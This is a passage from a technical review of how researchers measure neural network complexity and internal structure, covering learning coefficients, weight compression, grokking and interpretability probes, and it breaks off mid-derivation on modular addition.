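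For a bowl in *d* dimensions λ is d/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of weights, as Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. Neural networks have many valleys, which bring 2λ below the actual number of weights. In many networks, for instance, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output the same. Cullen and colleagues also point out that rewriting a network in different coordinates can change the usual curvature-based measures of flatness but does not change λ.

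*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to the two-part code. Suppose a sender and receiver share an architecture and agree on a finite list of models, such that every model the architecture can express is within ε of one on the list. They give shorter codewords to models that occupy more weight space. A model whose neighbourhood has volume V(ε) gets a codeword of length log(total volume / V(ε)), which is about λ log(1/ε) by the volume law.

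The best ε depends on the number of examples, *n*. An average error of ε per example adds about nε to the second part of the message, so making ε much smaller than 1/n lengthens the codeword and saves almost nothing. With ε proportional to 1/n, the whole message exceeds the ideal code for the data's true source by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

With a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so each unit of λ adds about 20 bits to the description length. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces their source exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language data, although treating each long chunk of text as one example makes it more reasonable.

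They also derive, less formally, how finely the weights need to be rounded. Rounding *d* weights to a spacing *h* divides the weight space into cells of volume h^d. If a cell may be about as large as the region of good settings, then h^d ≈ ε^λ, and the number of bits per weight is

log₂(1/h) ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

This compares volumes but not shapes. In the valley, w₁ needs a spacing of about √ε and w₂ needs no precision. Simple methods round both weights equally finely, which uses twice as many bits as the formula gives.

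### Testing the coefficient on Pythia

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with billions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights w\* and take many small random steps that tend downhill in loss, with a pull back towards w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = t × (average loss along the walk − loss at w\*),

where *t* sets how strongly the loss confines the walk. Wandering in a steep direction raises the loss by about 1/(2t) on average, and wandering in a flat direction doesn't raise it at all. Multiplying by *t* therefore gives half the number of steep directions, which matches the bowl and the valley.

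Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how much they could actually compress Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000, leaving out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. For each checkpoint, they clipped the weights to a range and rounded them to evenly spaced levels within it, choosing the range that increased the loss least. They then found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5, roughly where the loss begins to rise quickly.

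Copies with a higher λ̂ needed more levels. The relationship was nearly linear over a large range of training steps, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every model (1 would be a perfect fit), though the fits exclude copies outside that range. Other tolerances gave similar curves. When Urdshals and colleagues cut the weight matrices to low rank instead, copies with a higher λ̂ were again mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in the largest model's training. Copies with a higher λ̂ also mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. Noise of a fixed size gave less clear results, perhaps because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular to use.

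The estimates rose during training, smoothly in all but the three smallest models, so these language models became more complex and harder to compress as they improved. The two-part code can explain this. Its length for a model with average loss L on n examples is about nL + λ log n. With a million examples, lowering the loss by 0.01 bits per example saves 10,000 bits, enough to offset an increase of 500 in λ. However, this argument is about the amount of data, and Urdshals and colleagues note that extending it to training time is supported by experiments rather than theory.

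The steady rise in λ̂ also makes the straight lines weaker evidence of a link between λ̂ and the number of levels needed. Both rise with training, and any two quantities that rise together for 90,000 steps will be strongly correlated. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the curves look much the same when training step replaces λ̂ on the axis. Harder tests would compare different networks at the same stage of training or examine a stretch of training in which λ̂ falls.

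The results also don't support treating the estimates as absolute lengths. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list as a problem. At a tolerance ε of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula, if taken literally, would give a 6.9-billion-parameter language model a description length of a few hundred bits, about the same as the one-line program for the addition table. The formula holds only for small ε and leaves out constants, but an estimate this low suggests that the sampler also misses most of the model's complexity. Sampling can be accurate in deep linear networks, where the true λ is known.

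### Is there a best code for weights?

Low rank and repeated values are only two kinds of regularity. If a network's weights were the digits of π, the procedure of DeMoss and colleagues would probably find little to compress, even though a short program can print them. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved that there are codes for a transformer's weights that can capture every regularity.

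Shaw and colleagues' proof turns the transformer into a general-purpose computer. Most of the weights act as an interpreter, and extra tokens placed before the input hold the program it runs. The code assigns these weights a length equal to that of the program plus a constant. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the shortest total description under this code comes within a constant of the shortest under any two-part code, for any dataset. They call codes with this property asymptotically optimal. The constant may be large, though, so the theorem guarantees little about a particular network trained on a particular dataset.

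Shaw and colleagues then built a version that can be used to train a network. It assigns fewer bits to weights that need less precision and to weights that cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The training set had 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40 digits.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Correct on training strings | Correct on longer strings |
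|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled by hand from a correct program | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Listing the training answers takes one bit each, or 100,000 bits. The second network's description is 28 times longer than the list it was supposed to compress, and the third's is over 100 times shorter. The short solution scores far better on the objective, but training from random weights did not find it. Shaw and colleagues found one possible reason in a smaller experiment, where a network had to copy four binary digits. The trained code had a single broad cluster of weight values, while the short solution they built by hand used several narrow clusters, which take far fewer bits to encode.

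Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, takes a more familiar quantity, the overall size of the weights. Most training methods include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Musat considers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers as many times as a problem requires, and restricts every weight to multiples of a fixed step δ. For a function of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible weights satisfy

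min Σ|w|^p / δ^p ~ K / log₂ K,

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The exponent *p* can be any number from 1 upwards, and 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay.

This is because every nonzero weight is at least δ in size, so the left side is at least N, the number of nonzero weights. Listing the positions of those weights is enough to describe the network, and takes about log₂ N bits per weight, or N log₂ N in total. Musat also shows that a network can store a program at nearly the same rate, in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights. So K is about N log₂ N, which makes N about K / log₂ K.

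Convergence to the limit can be slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix constructed in Musat's proof to store it has about 375,000.

The result depends on the fixed step. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay can keep their weights small and still store information in the fine digits of those weights, which Musat's networks do not have. The theorem also covers only the best possible weights, and training can end far from them, as it did in the parity experiment. A small weight norm therefore does not measure description length in an ordinary network.

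### Tolerance, sampler and architecture

DeMoss and colleagues used a tolerance ε of 1 for their main results. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a network gives the right answer may then fall from 100% to 37%, where guessing would give 0.9%. Larger tolerances gave smaller files, and the sizes roughly followed a straight line when plotted against log ε. The volume law predicts that form, with a slope set by λ, so the slope might be more useful than the size at any one tolerance. One way to choose ε is to minimize the total description length. With 2,554 training answers, a tolerance of 1 can add about 3,700 bits to the data part, so it shortens the total only if it removes more than that from the file.

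Estimates of λ depend heavily on the sampler. Cullen and colleagues took one trained network and varied only the step size and the strength of the pull towards w\*, and the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They conclude that estimates are comparable only when these settings are the same. Urdshals and colleagues kept the settings fixed within each model but used steps over 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, so their estimates can't be used to rank models of different sizes. The only theoretically recommended value of *t* was too unstable to use. The same difficulty arises within a single network. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes measurements of single attention heads, whole layers and a full model, and the researchers scaled the step size and pull by hand for each.

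Checkpoints from the middle of training pose a further problem, because λ describes a minimum and training may not have reached one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out that on a plain slope the walk drifts downhill and the average loss falls below the starting loss. The estimate is then negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent, and its size depends on how far the walk can stray.

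Cai therefore uses the variance of the loss along the walk, which needs no starting value, and subtracts the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, this noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 passes through the data. The raw variance kept falling between the 40th and 100th passes in all five networks. With the noise removed, the variance reached a low point in mid-training and then rose, so the uncorrected measurement showed the wrong direction of change.

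The measured length depends on the architecture, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. All these codes assume that the receiver already has the architecture, so they don't count the bits needed to describe it. A network with addition modulo 113 built into its wiring would need almost no information in its weights, while a general-purpose transformer has to store the whole procedure there. Extra capacity can also lengthen the code without changing the function the network computes. Shaw and colleagues compared ways of encoding weights that run a stored program. When the layers shared weights and the code rounded them and left out unused program space, the code length was close to the program's length. Without those measures, their bound on the code length grew with the number of layers and the space available, however short the program was.

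## Does a network become simpler when it begins to generalise?

Some small networks fit their training data early but solve unseen cases only much later, a change researchers call grokking. Researchers can compare the version of the network that has memorised the training set with the later version that generalises. Both answer the training questions correctly, so if the later version has a shorter description, training has found a simpler way to fit the same data.

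*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, with an unrelated symbol for each number. The network got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalised until about step 100,000, and needed nearly a million steps to get the other half of the table right.

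The delay depends mainly on how much of the table is in the training set. Power and colleagues typically found a delay when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on training and held-out answers rose almost together. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives figures for fully connected networks, which have no attention and link every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. On modular arithmetic, 41% more training data halved the time to generalisation, while doubling the width of the layers shortened it only by a factor of 1.2.

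### Compressed size during training

DeMoss and colleagues used their compression procedure to follow small transformers through training on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random starting points for each task. In the networks that generalised, the compressed size of the coarse-grained weights rose during memorisation and fell as accuracy on unseen problems improved. This rise and fall appeared at several values of the tolerance ε. They also trained networks without regularisation, which is any addition to training that favours simpler solutions. Those networks became complex as they memorised, stayed complex and did not generalise.

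The choice of regularisation complicates this result. DeMoss and colleagues combined weight decay with random noise in the weights and a penalty on weight matrices that take many simple pieces to reproduce. The noise makes the fine digits of the weights useless, and the penalty reduces the number of pieces. Since their procedure measures complexity by rounding off fine digits and dropping weak pieces, training pushed the networks directly towards a low score. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same regularisation was applied while complexity was rising. But the unregularised networks are a poor control, since they differ from the others both in regularisation and in whether they generalised. They might also have generalised with more training, as Power and colleagues' network did in a million-step run without weight decay.

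Detecting the pattern also depends on a good compressor, since rounding alone did not reveal the rise and fall in complexity in addition and subtraction networks trained with only weight decay. Although the networks became simpler, even the smallest compressed files were too large to give an informative generalisation bound, so the measured sizes can't explain why the networks succeeded.

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, found a similar fall without compressing any weights. They moved in a straight line from one input to another and checked whether the network's output also changed along a straight line. If it does, one linear rule can handle both inputs. From many such pairs, they estimated how many different linear rules the network uses, which they call the linear mapping number. If the inputs fall into ten equal groups, each with its own rule, the number is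 10. In three-layer fully connected networks trained on three small tasks, this number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation.

Two details of their results weaken the link between simplicity and generalisation. An untrained network is nearly linear, so it also scores as simple. In one task, the linear mapping number rose again after the network had generalised. The task was to mark the positions where two five-digit binary strings differ. A network can treat the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as one case or as two, so there are three or four cases per position, and 15 or 20 across all five positions. The number changed direction at about 15 and 20, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two correct solutions. They did not examine the network's mechanism to check this.

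### Spectral entropy of activations

Another way to look for simplification is to measure how widely the activations spread. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, did this for the last layer before the output. The activations for many inputs form a cloud of points, which stretches further in some directions than in others. If the layer has *d* units and p_k is the share of the total variance along the cloud's *k*-th main direction, the normalised spectral entropy is

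H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d.

H is 1 if the cloud spreads equally in every direction and 0 if it lies on a single line. Raising *d* to the power H gives an effective number of directions.

Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with 128 units on addition modulo 97, using ten random starting points. On average, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 when accuracy on unseen sums reached 99%, or from about 44 effective directions to 19. They describe 0.609 as a critical threshold and report that every run crossed it before generalising, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

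The paper's own figures contradict the claim that H falls below 0.609 before a network generalises. That threshold is the average value of H at generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. The paper also describes the decline as steady, so a run that generalised at 0.654 can't already have crossed 0.609. In a repeat with five runs, three generalised while H was still above the threshold. The lead of 1,020 steps is measured from the first time H dropped by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps, not from when it crossed the threshold. That steep drop came before 99% accuracy in all ten runs, although accuracy may already have been climbing. In a harder task with permutations of five objects, the steep drop came first in only five of ten runs.

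Truong and colleagues also report an incorrect confidence interval. They give a correlation of −0.248 between H and the overall size of the weights, with a 95% interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which excludes the estimate itself. This is almost exactly the range expected by chance for 1,556 measurements if the true correlation were zero, so they may have printed the wrong interval. The usual formula gives about −0.29 to −0.20, but even this is too narrow because it treats successive measurements from ten runs as independent.

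To test whether the collapse matters, they kept the cloud spread out by replacing 10% of each activation with the activation for another example at every training step. Generalisation then took an average of 19,420 steps instead of 14,360, a difference of 5,060, though the text gives 5,020. The *p*-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.09. The evidence is stronger in a second version, where they also rescaled the weights so that their overall size changed as it normally would during training. There the delay was 8,304 steps, with a *p*-value of 0.00005, and two of the 30 runs did not generalise in the time allowed.

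These experiments show that mixing slows generalisation, but the reason is unclear. Mixing also feeds the output layer misleading information, which could slow learning by itself, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out such side effects. All ten runs in the first version still generalised, so if mixing prevented the collapse, generalisation does not require it. Alternatively, mixing may only have slowed the collapse, in which case it may have delayed both the collapse and generalisation together.

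A network's entropy can collapse without the network generalising. Truong and colleagues trained a fully connected network on addition modulo 41, and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below any value in the transformers. Its activations had concentrated on a few directions, but these had almost no relation to the periodic structure of the sums, and its accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. They suggest that fully connected networks lack the architecture for the task, but Liu and colleagues' fully connected networks learned addition modulo 31 when trained on 80% of the table.

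### Simple weights and simple activations

Spectral entropy and compressed file size can disagree because the first depends on how the activations spread and the second on how much the weights store. Suppose a layer places every training example at its own point on a single line, and the next layer computes the answer from that position. The activations have zero spectral entropy, but the weights still have to store a complete table of answers. A layer that copies its input unchanged follows a very short rule, but its activations spread in as many directions as its inputs do.

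A compressed file is therefore better evidence about the length of a rule. An effective theory also needs coarse variables in the activations. But entropy depends only on how much the activations vary along each direction, and a direction with little variation may still matter for the output.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measures a dimension of the gradients rather than of the weights or activations. Gradients are the numbers that determine how training changes each weight. Wang places the weights on an artificial graph and lets unusually large gradients spill over to neighbouring weights, which may set off a cascade of further spills. The size of the largest cascade grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights and D is the dimension. D rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as the networks learned, so doubling the number of weights multiplied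 the largest cascade by about 1.9 before the change and 2.3 after it. Independent random gradients gave a D of 0.99.

The rise suggests that gradients became more coordinated, but it does not measure description length and does not conflict with a fall in complexity. Wang's main experiments also do not test generalisation, because the networks learned a function with only four possible inputs and were trained and tested on the same four. Wang reports that a companion study found the same change in a transformer learning addition modulo 59, with some sums held out from training.

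### Room to memorise

In all these cases except Wang's, the network memorised before it began to simplify. A network that learned the rule immediately would have no memorised answers to discard. Whether a network memorises first depends partly on how much it can store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training transformers on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it took 64 × 11 = 704 bits to specify. The amount memorised is the number of bits saved by encoding the strings with the trained model's predictions. As the training set grew, this total rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6.86 million weights can memorise roughly 35,000 of these strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights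 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added precision was not used for memorisation.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method to small transformers that predict a single answer, and found about 0.785 bits per weight. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tasks and training procedures. Song and Ye then trained networks of many sizes on half of the modular division table. Many networks with more than enough room to memorise the training answers generalised with no delay, so having that room does not alone lead to grokking.

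Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. For each network size, they timed how long a network took to memorise random answers and how long it took to generalise on division. Larger networks memorised faster. Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule, although the match had a systematic offset. They extrapolated the two times and predicted that no network of any size would consistently grok once the modulus exceeded about 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

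A rise and fall in complexity is therefore probably a feature of networks that memorise first, and networks can generalise without it. Song and Ye did not measure complexity during training, so this is an inference.

Their capacity figures give more direct evidence of a short rule than a complexity curve does, because they compare a network with the list of answers rather than only with its own past. By their count, listing half of the division table modulo 113 takes about 43,300 bits, which would need roughly 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that got nearly every answer right, in both halves of the table, had slightly fewer weights than that, so their measured capacity was too small for the list. The margin is small, and the capacity figure is only what training managed to store, which may be less than the true limit.

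### Language models during training

Text contains both general patterns and passages that a model can only memorise. Morris and colleagues separate the two with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If the trained model needs 20 bits to encode a passage and the reference model needs 50, the 30-bit difference counts as unintended memorisation. If both need 20, the trained model's compression of the passage counts as generalisation.

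Models given little text memorised it until they reached capacity. With larger training sets, unintended memorisation fell and predictions on new text improved. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, but they compared separate models trained on different amounts of data rather than observing a late change in a single run. Their measure of memorisation also depends on the reference model, because it would count any general rule that the reference model lacked as memorisation. Still, the result suggests that general patterns can replace memorised passages in a model at capacity without reducing the total number of bits it uses.

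Complexity can rise while a model acquires useful structure. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, as it trained. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape where the activations lie. This dimension fell for most of training, including a steep drop just before some attention heads began to link grammatically connected words. It then rose abruptly until the model began to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and then declined again.

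Chen and colleagues call the rise in measured complexity a memorisation phase, although their main evidence for memorisation is the rise itself. During this phase, the model was acquiring attention patterns that it needed for grammar. When the researchers penalised those patterns throughout training, the grammatical ability did not develop. The size of the weights, another common measure of complexity, rose throughout training, so whether complexity rises or falls depends on the measure.

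In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effective number of directions in the activations of the Pythia models and OLMo, another family with public training checkpoints. They used the same kind of entropy as Truong and colleagues. The number fell sharply at the start of training, grew two- to threefold and then shrank. As it grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. As it shrank, the models became much better at factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both periods.

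Not every study finds the later contraction in the larger models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which treats training as lossy compression, found that the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters first expanded its representations and then compressed them. The model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of data, was still expanding its representations late in training. The paper attributes this to the larger model needing more training.

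Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions with the most variation carry the information the model uses. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 89.6% of the science questions correctly. Removing the ten strongest directions lowered its accuracy only to 89.3%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and keeping only the strongest 50 gave 32.7%. The strongest directions largely determine the entropy, but the model also needs information from the rest of the activations. Entropy could therefore fall while most of the detail the model needs stays the same.

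### Why did Pythia become harder to compress?

Unlike the modular arithmetic networks, the Pythia models studied by Urdshals and colleagues became harder to compress during training, even as they got better at predicting text. Part of the motivation for their compression measure is that a memorised solution should occupy a large fraction of the weights and a general one only a small fraction. By that reasoning, the trend would suggest that Pythia was mostly memorising, but there are several other explanations.

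One difference is that language contains far more to learn than addition. Once a network has learned the rule for addition, it has nothing more to learn, and regularisation can remove what remains of the memorised answers. A language model can keep learning rarer words, facts and constructions, each of which takes some bits to store but reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text.

The networks also differ in how much of their training data they can store. Even at Song and Ye's lower figure, DeMoss and colleagues' addition network could store its training answers almost nine times over. At 3.6 bits per weight, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model can hold about 25 billion bits, but it trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. That is less than a tenth of a bit per token, so the model could never have stored all its data and then discarded it. This explains why there was no large fall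 in complexity like the one in grokking. It doesn't show that the added complexity consisted of rules, since a model can also keep memorising selected passages.

A second explanation is that each skill becomes simpler while the total description length grows because the model learns more skills. Suppose a model first stores examples of a skill in 10,000 bits and later replaces them with a 500-bit rule. After 100 skills, the rules take up 50,000 bits, five times the peak for a single skill, even though each skill now takes 20 times fewer bits. The rise and fall that Chen and colleagues saw around the learning of grammar would fit this account, but they measured the activations of the whole model, not the description length of a single skill. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar and accompanying changes in representations,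 and does not measure a skill's description length either.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by applying DeMoss and colleagues' criterion to one skill at a time. For example, Baherwani and colleagues have already identified when Pythia models learn to continue a repeated sequence. Researchers could take copies of these models saved later in training and simplify their weights as far as possible while preserving performance on that task alone. If the skill becomes simpler, they should be able to simplify later copies further.

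Regularisation probably accounts for part of the difference. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), very small language models trained with little weight decay predicted text well but became much worse after rounding. So, depending on how it was trained, a model can perform well and still be hard to compress. In the same study, lower loss generally went with a higher effective rank in the matrix that turns final activations into predictions, although many poor models also had a high rank. But weak regularisation would mainly explain why a network fails to shrink, and would be less useful for explaining why Pythia's complexity kept rising for tens of thousands of steps.

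The most important difference may be that DeMoss and colleagues compared two solutions to the same problem, while Urdshals and colleagues compared models of different quality. A grokking network fits its training data almost perfectly both before and after it generalises. Urdshals and colleagues allowed each copy's loss to rise by 0.5 from its own starting value. If an early copy has a loss of 3 and a later one has a loss of 2, the limits are 3.5 and 2.5. The later copy must therefore predict better after simplification than the early copy did before simplification, so it is not surprising that it needs more bits.

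It would be fairer to simplify both copies until they had the same loss and then compare their sizes. If the later copy were smaller, Pythia would have become simpler in the same sense as the addition networks, even though its full description had grown. Until someone makes this comparison, we can't say that the two sets of results contradict each other.

### Which change would count as evidence?

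A fall in complexity is evidence of a shorter rule only if performance on the training data stays the same and regularisation alone would not produce the fall. Training an identical network on random answers, with the same regularisation, would test the second condition. That network can only store a list of the answers, so any fall in its complexity after it has fitted them can't come from finding a rule. This control matters because part of the change Rajpal and Goodman measured remained when they scrambled the training target. For the modular arithmetic networks, a fall with the real table but not with a random one would be much better evidence than the present comparison with unregularised networks.

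A rise in a network's description length can also be evidence of structure, if it saves even more bits in encoding text. The savings have to be on text the model has not seen, because memorising passages would also save bits on the training data. Nobody can yet check this reliably for Pythia, because neither the estimated learning coefficients nor the simple rounding methods give trustworthy description lengths.

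## What is a new internal basis, and how is one recognised?

The other sign of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues propose is a new internal basis. It concerns the quantities a network computes with, rather than how much information it stores.

Suppose a layer has three units. Each input then produces three numbers, which mark a point in a room. The room's three axes, one per unit, form a basis because steps along them can reach any point. Any other three directions that don't all lie in one plane would also form a basis. Now suppose the inputs only produce points on a flat sheet of paper through the centre of the room. The sheet is a two-dimensional subspace, and two directions are enough to reach any point on it.

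A manifold, unlike a subspace, can curve. If the points fall on a ring drawn on the paper, a single number, its angle, locates each one. The ring's intrinsic dimension is 1, although it needs a two-dimensional subspace and sits in a three-dimensional room. A coiled spring also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it needs all three dimensions of the room.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) relates a manifold's shape to the quantity it represents. If a network represents each value of a quantity as a distinct point, with nearby values at nearby points, then a stretch of time becomes a curve, a cyclic quantity becomes a loop, and a map becomes a sheet that may bend.

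### Rotating the axes

A network's behaviour may not favour any particular basis. Suppose a researcher rotates all of a layer's activations and adjusts the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. If R is the rotation and W is the next layer's weight matrix, the new weights are WR⁻¹, and

WR⁻¹ × Rx = Wx.

Each unit now has different activations, but every output stays the same, so no test of the outputs could show that the old axes were the right ones.

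A nonlinearity between the two steps can single out the directions that correspond to individual units. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating activations before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, even if the rotation is undone afterwards. Training may align meaningful quantities with individual units as a result, though it doesn't have to.

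Rotation preserves the distances between activations, so if they form a ring, the ring and the plane it lies in are firmer findings than the two axes someone draws through it.

### Tools for finding directions and shapes

| Tool | Takes in | Returns | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Activations | Perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them | Large variation marks the important directions |
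| Nearest-neighbour estimate | Distances between activations | An intrinsic dimension | Many closely spaced points and little noise |
| Linear probe | Activations, each with a known value of some quantity | A direction, and how well it predicts the quantity | The quantity changes steadily along a straight line |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A large dictionary of directions, with a few active for each input | Every activation is close to a sum of a few directions |
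| Splitting test | Activations within a small subspace | Whether they separate into simpler features | The subspace contains one complete feature |
| Manifold Probe | Activations, each with a known value of some quantity | A curve or surface | The quantity's contribution adds to everything else and is independent of it |

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the activations form a ring, it finds the plane containing the ring but doesn't reveal that one number would locate each point. Ranking directions by variation can also be a poor guide to which ones matter. The Pythia model that Li and colleagues tested answered science questions almost as well without its ten strongest directions.

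Nearest-neighbour methods estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with search distance. Doubling a small search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by 2^d on a *d*-dimensional manifold. Noise can make a curve look higher-dimensional at very short distances, and at long distances the search may include points from a different turn of the same curve.

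Dimension estimates don't distinguish a ring from a straight line, since both have dimension 1. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, used persistent homology, which joins points that lie within a given distance of each other and counts the holes that persist as that distance increases. A ring has one loop, a filled disc has none, and the surface of a doughnut has two loops and an enclosed hollow. The researchers report that the method is less reliable for small holes and sometimes misclassifies a ring as a disc.

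A linear probe is a regression that fits a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* predicts a known quantity from an activation *x*. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict the number of characters so far in the current line from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations. The probe had an R² of 0.985, yet the average activations for different counts followed a curve that twisted through six dimensions. A linear probe can be accurate on such a curve, just as a point's height on an upright spring determines how far along the wire it is.

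A good probe doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, grades evidence on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A probe alone belongs near the bottom of this scale.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, called superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a layer of *n* dimensions can represent many more than *n* features if their directions are nearly perpendicular. The autoencoder turns each activation into a long list of coefficients, mostly zeros, and rebuilds the activation by adding up directions weighted by those coefficients. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many nonzero coefficients. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states the assumption precisely, which is that each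 activation is approximately a nonnegative combination of at most *k* directions from one fixed dictionary.

Such a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so it is not strictly a basis. The same vector can be built in many ways, and the penalty on coefficients selects one of them. The penalty also favours particular directions when rotated ones would otherwise work equally well. But a dictionary splits a continuous quantity across separate features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features spread along the character-count curve, with two active at a time for most counts, and they call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

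Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed tests of whether a multi-dimensional feature splits into simpler ones. They look for candidate features by clustering the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A two-dimensional feature splits if some choice of axes makes its coordinates independent, or if only one coordinate is ever active at a time. Independent coordinates can fill a rectangle, and coordinates that are never active together form a cross. A ring meets neither condition, so it does not split. At its rightmost point the vertical coordinate must be zero, so knowing one coordinate restricts the other, whichever axes are chosen.

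A ring in a model's representations can have more than one cause. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a separate feature for each month, with the features arranged in a circle that matches how often they are active together. It contrasts this with similar shapes that arise even when the inputs are uncorrelated, which suggests that in those cases the task itself led the model to encode a value.

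Modell's Manifold Probe extends the linear probe to curved shapes. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year a song came out. The Manifold Probe searches for a function *f* of the year *z* and a linear readout of the activation *x* that agree as closely as possible, by minimising

Σ (f(z) − w·x − b)² + penalties.

The penalties discourage large weights *w* and functions that wiggle. The function must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise setting both *f* and the readout to zero would give perfect agreement. The probe then finds a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A final regression finds the direction *u* in which the activations change with each function, and the estimated manifold is

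φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

These functions are again unique only up to rotation. For example, if the hours are arranged on a ring, a sine and a cosine fit as well as the same pair shifted by two hours.

Modell used the probe to find a curve for release years in the language model Llama 2-7b. Adding points on the curve to the activations shifted the model's answers towards the chosen years, so the model uses something on or near that curve. The assumption of independence is a weakness, since a song's style and release year are related. Modell also notes that the probe may need tens of thousands of labelled examples for large models.

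### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is simple enough that we can work through a learned basis completely. Let *p* be the modulus, *k* a whole number called the frequency, and w = 2πk/p. The procedure has three steps.

1. Each number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle. Counting from 0 to *p* goes around the circle *k* times.
2. The angles for *a* and *b* add up through two identities from trigonometry:

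   cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. Each possible answer *c* gets a score:

   cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos w(a+b−c).

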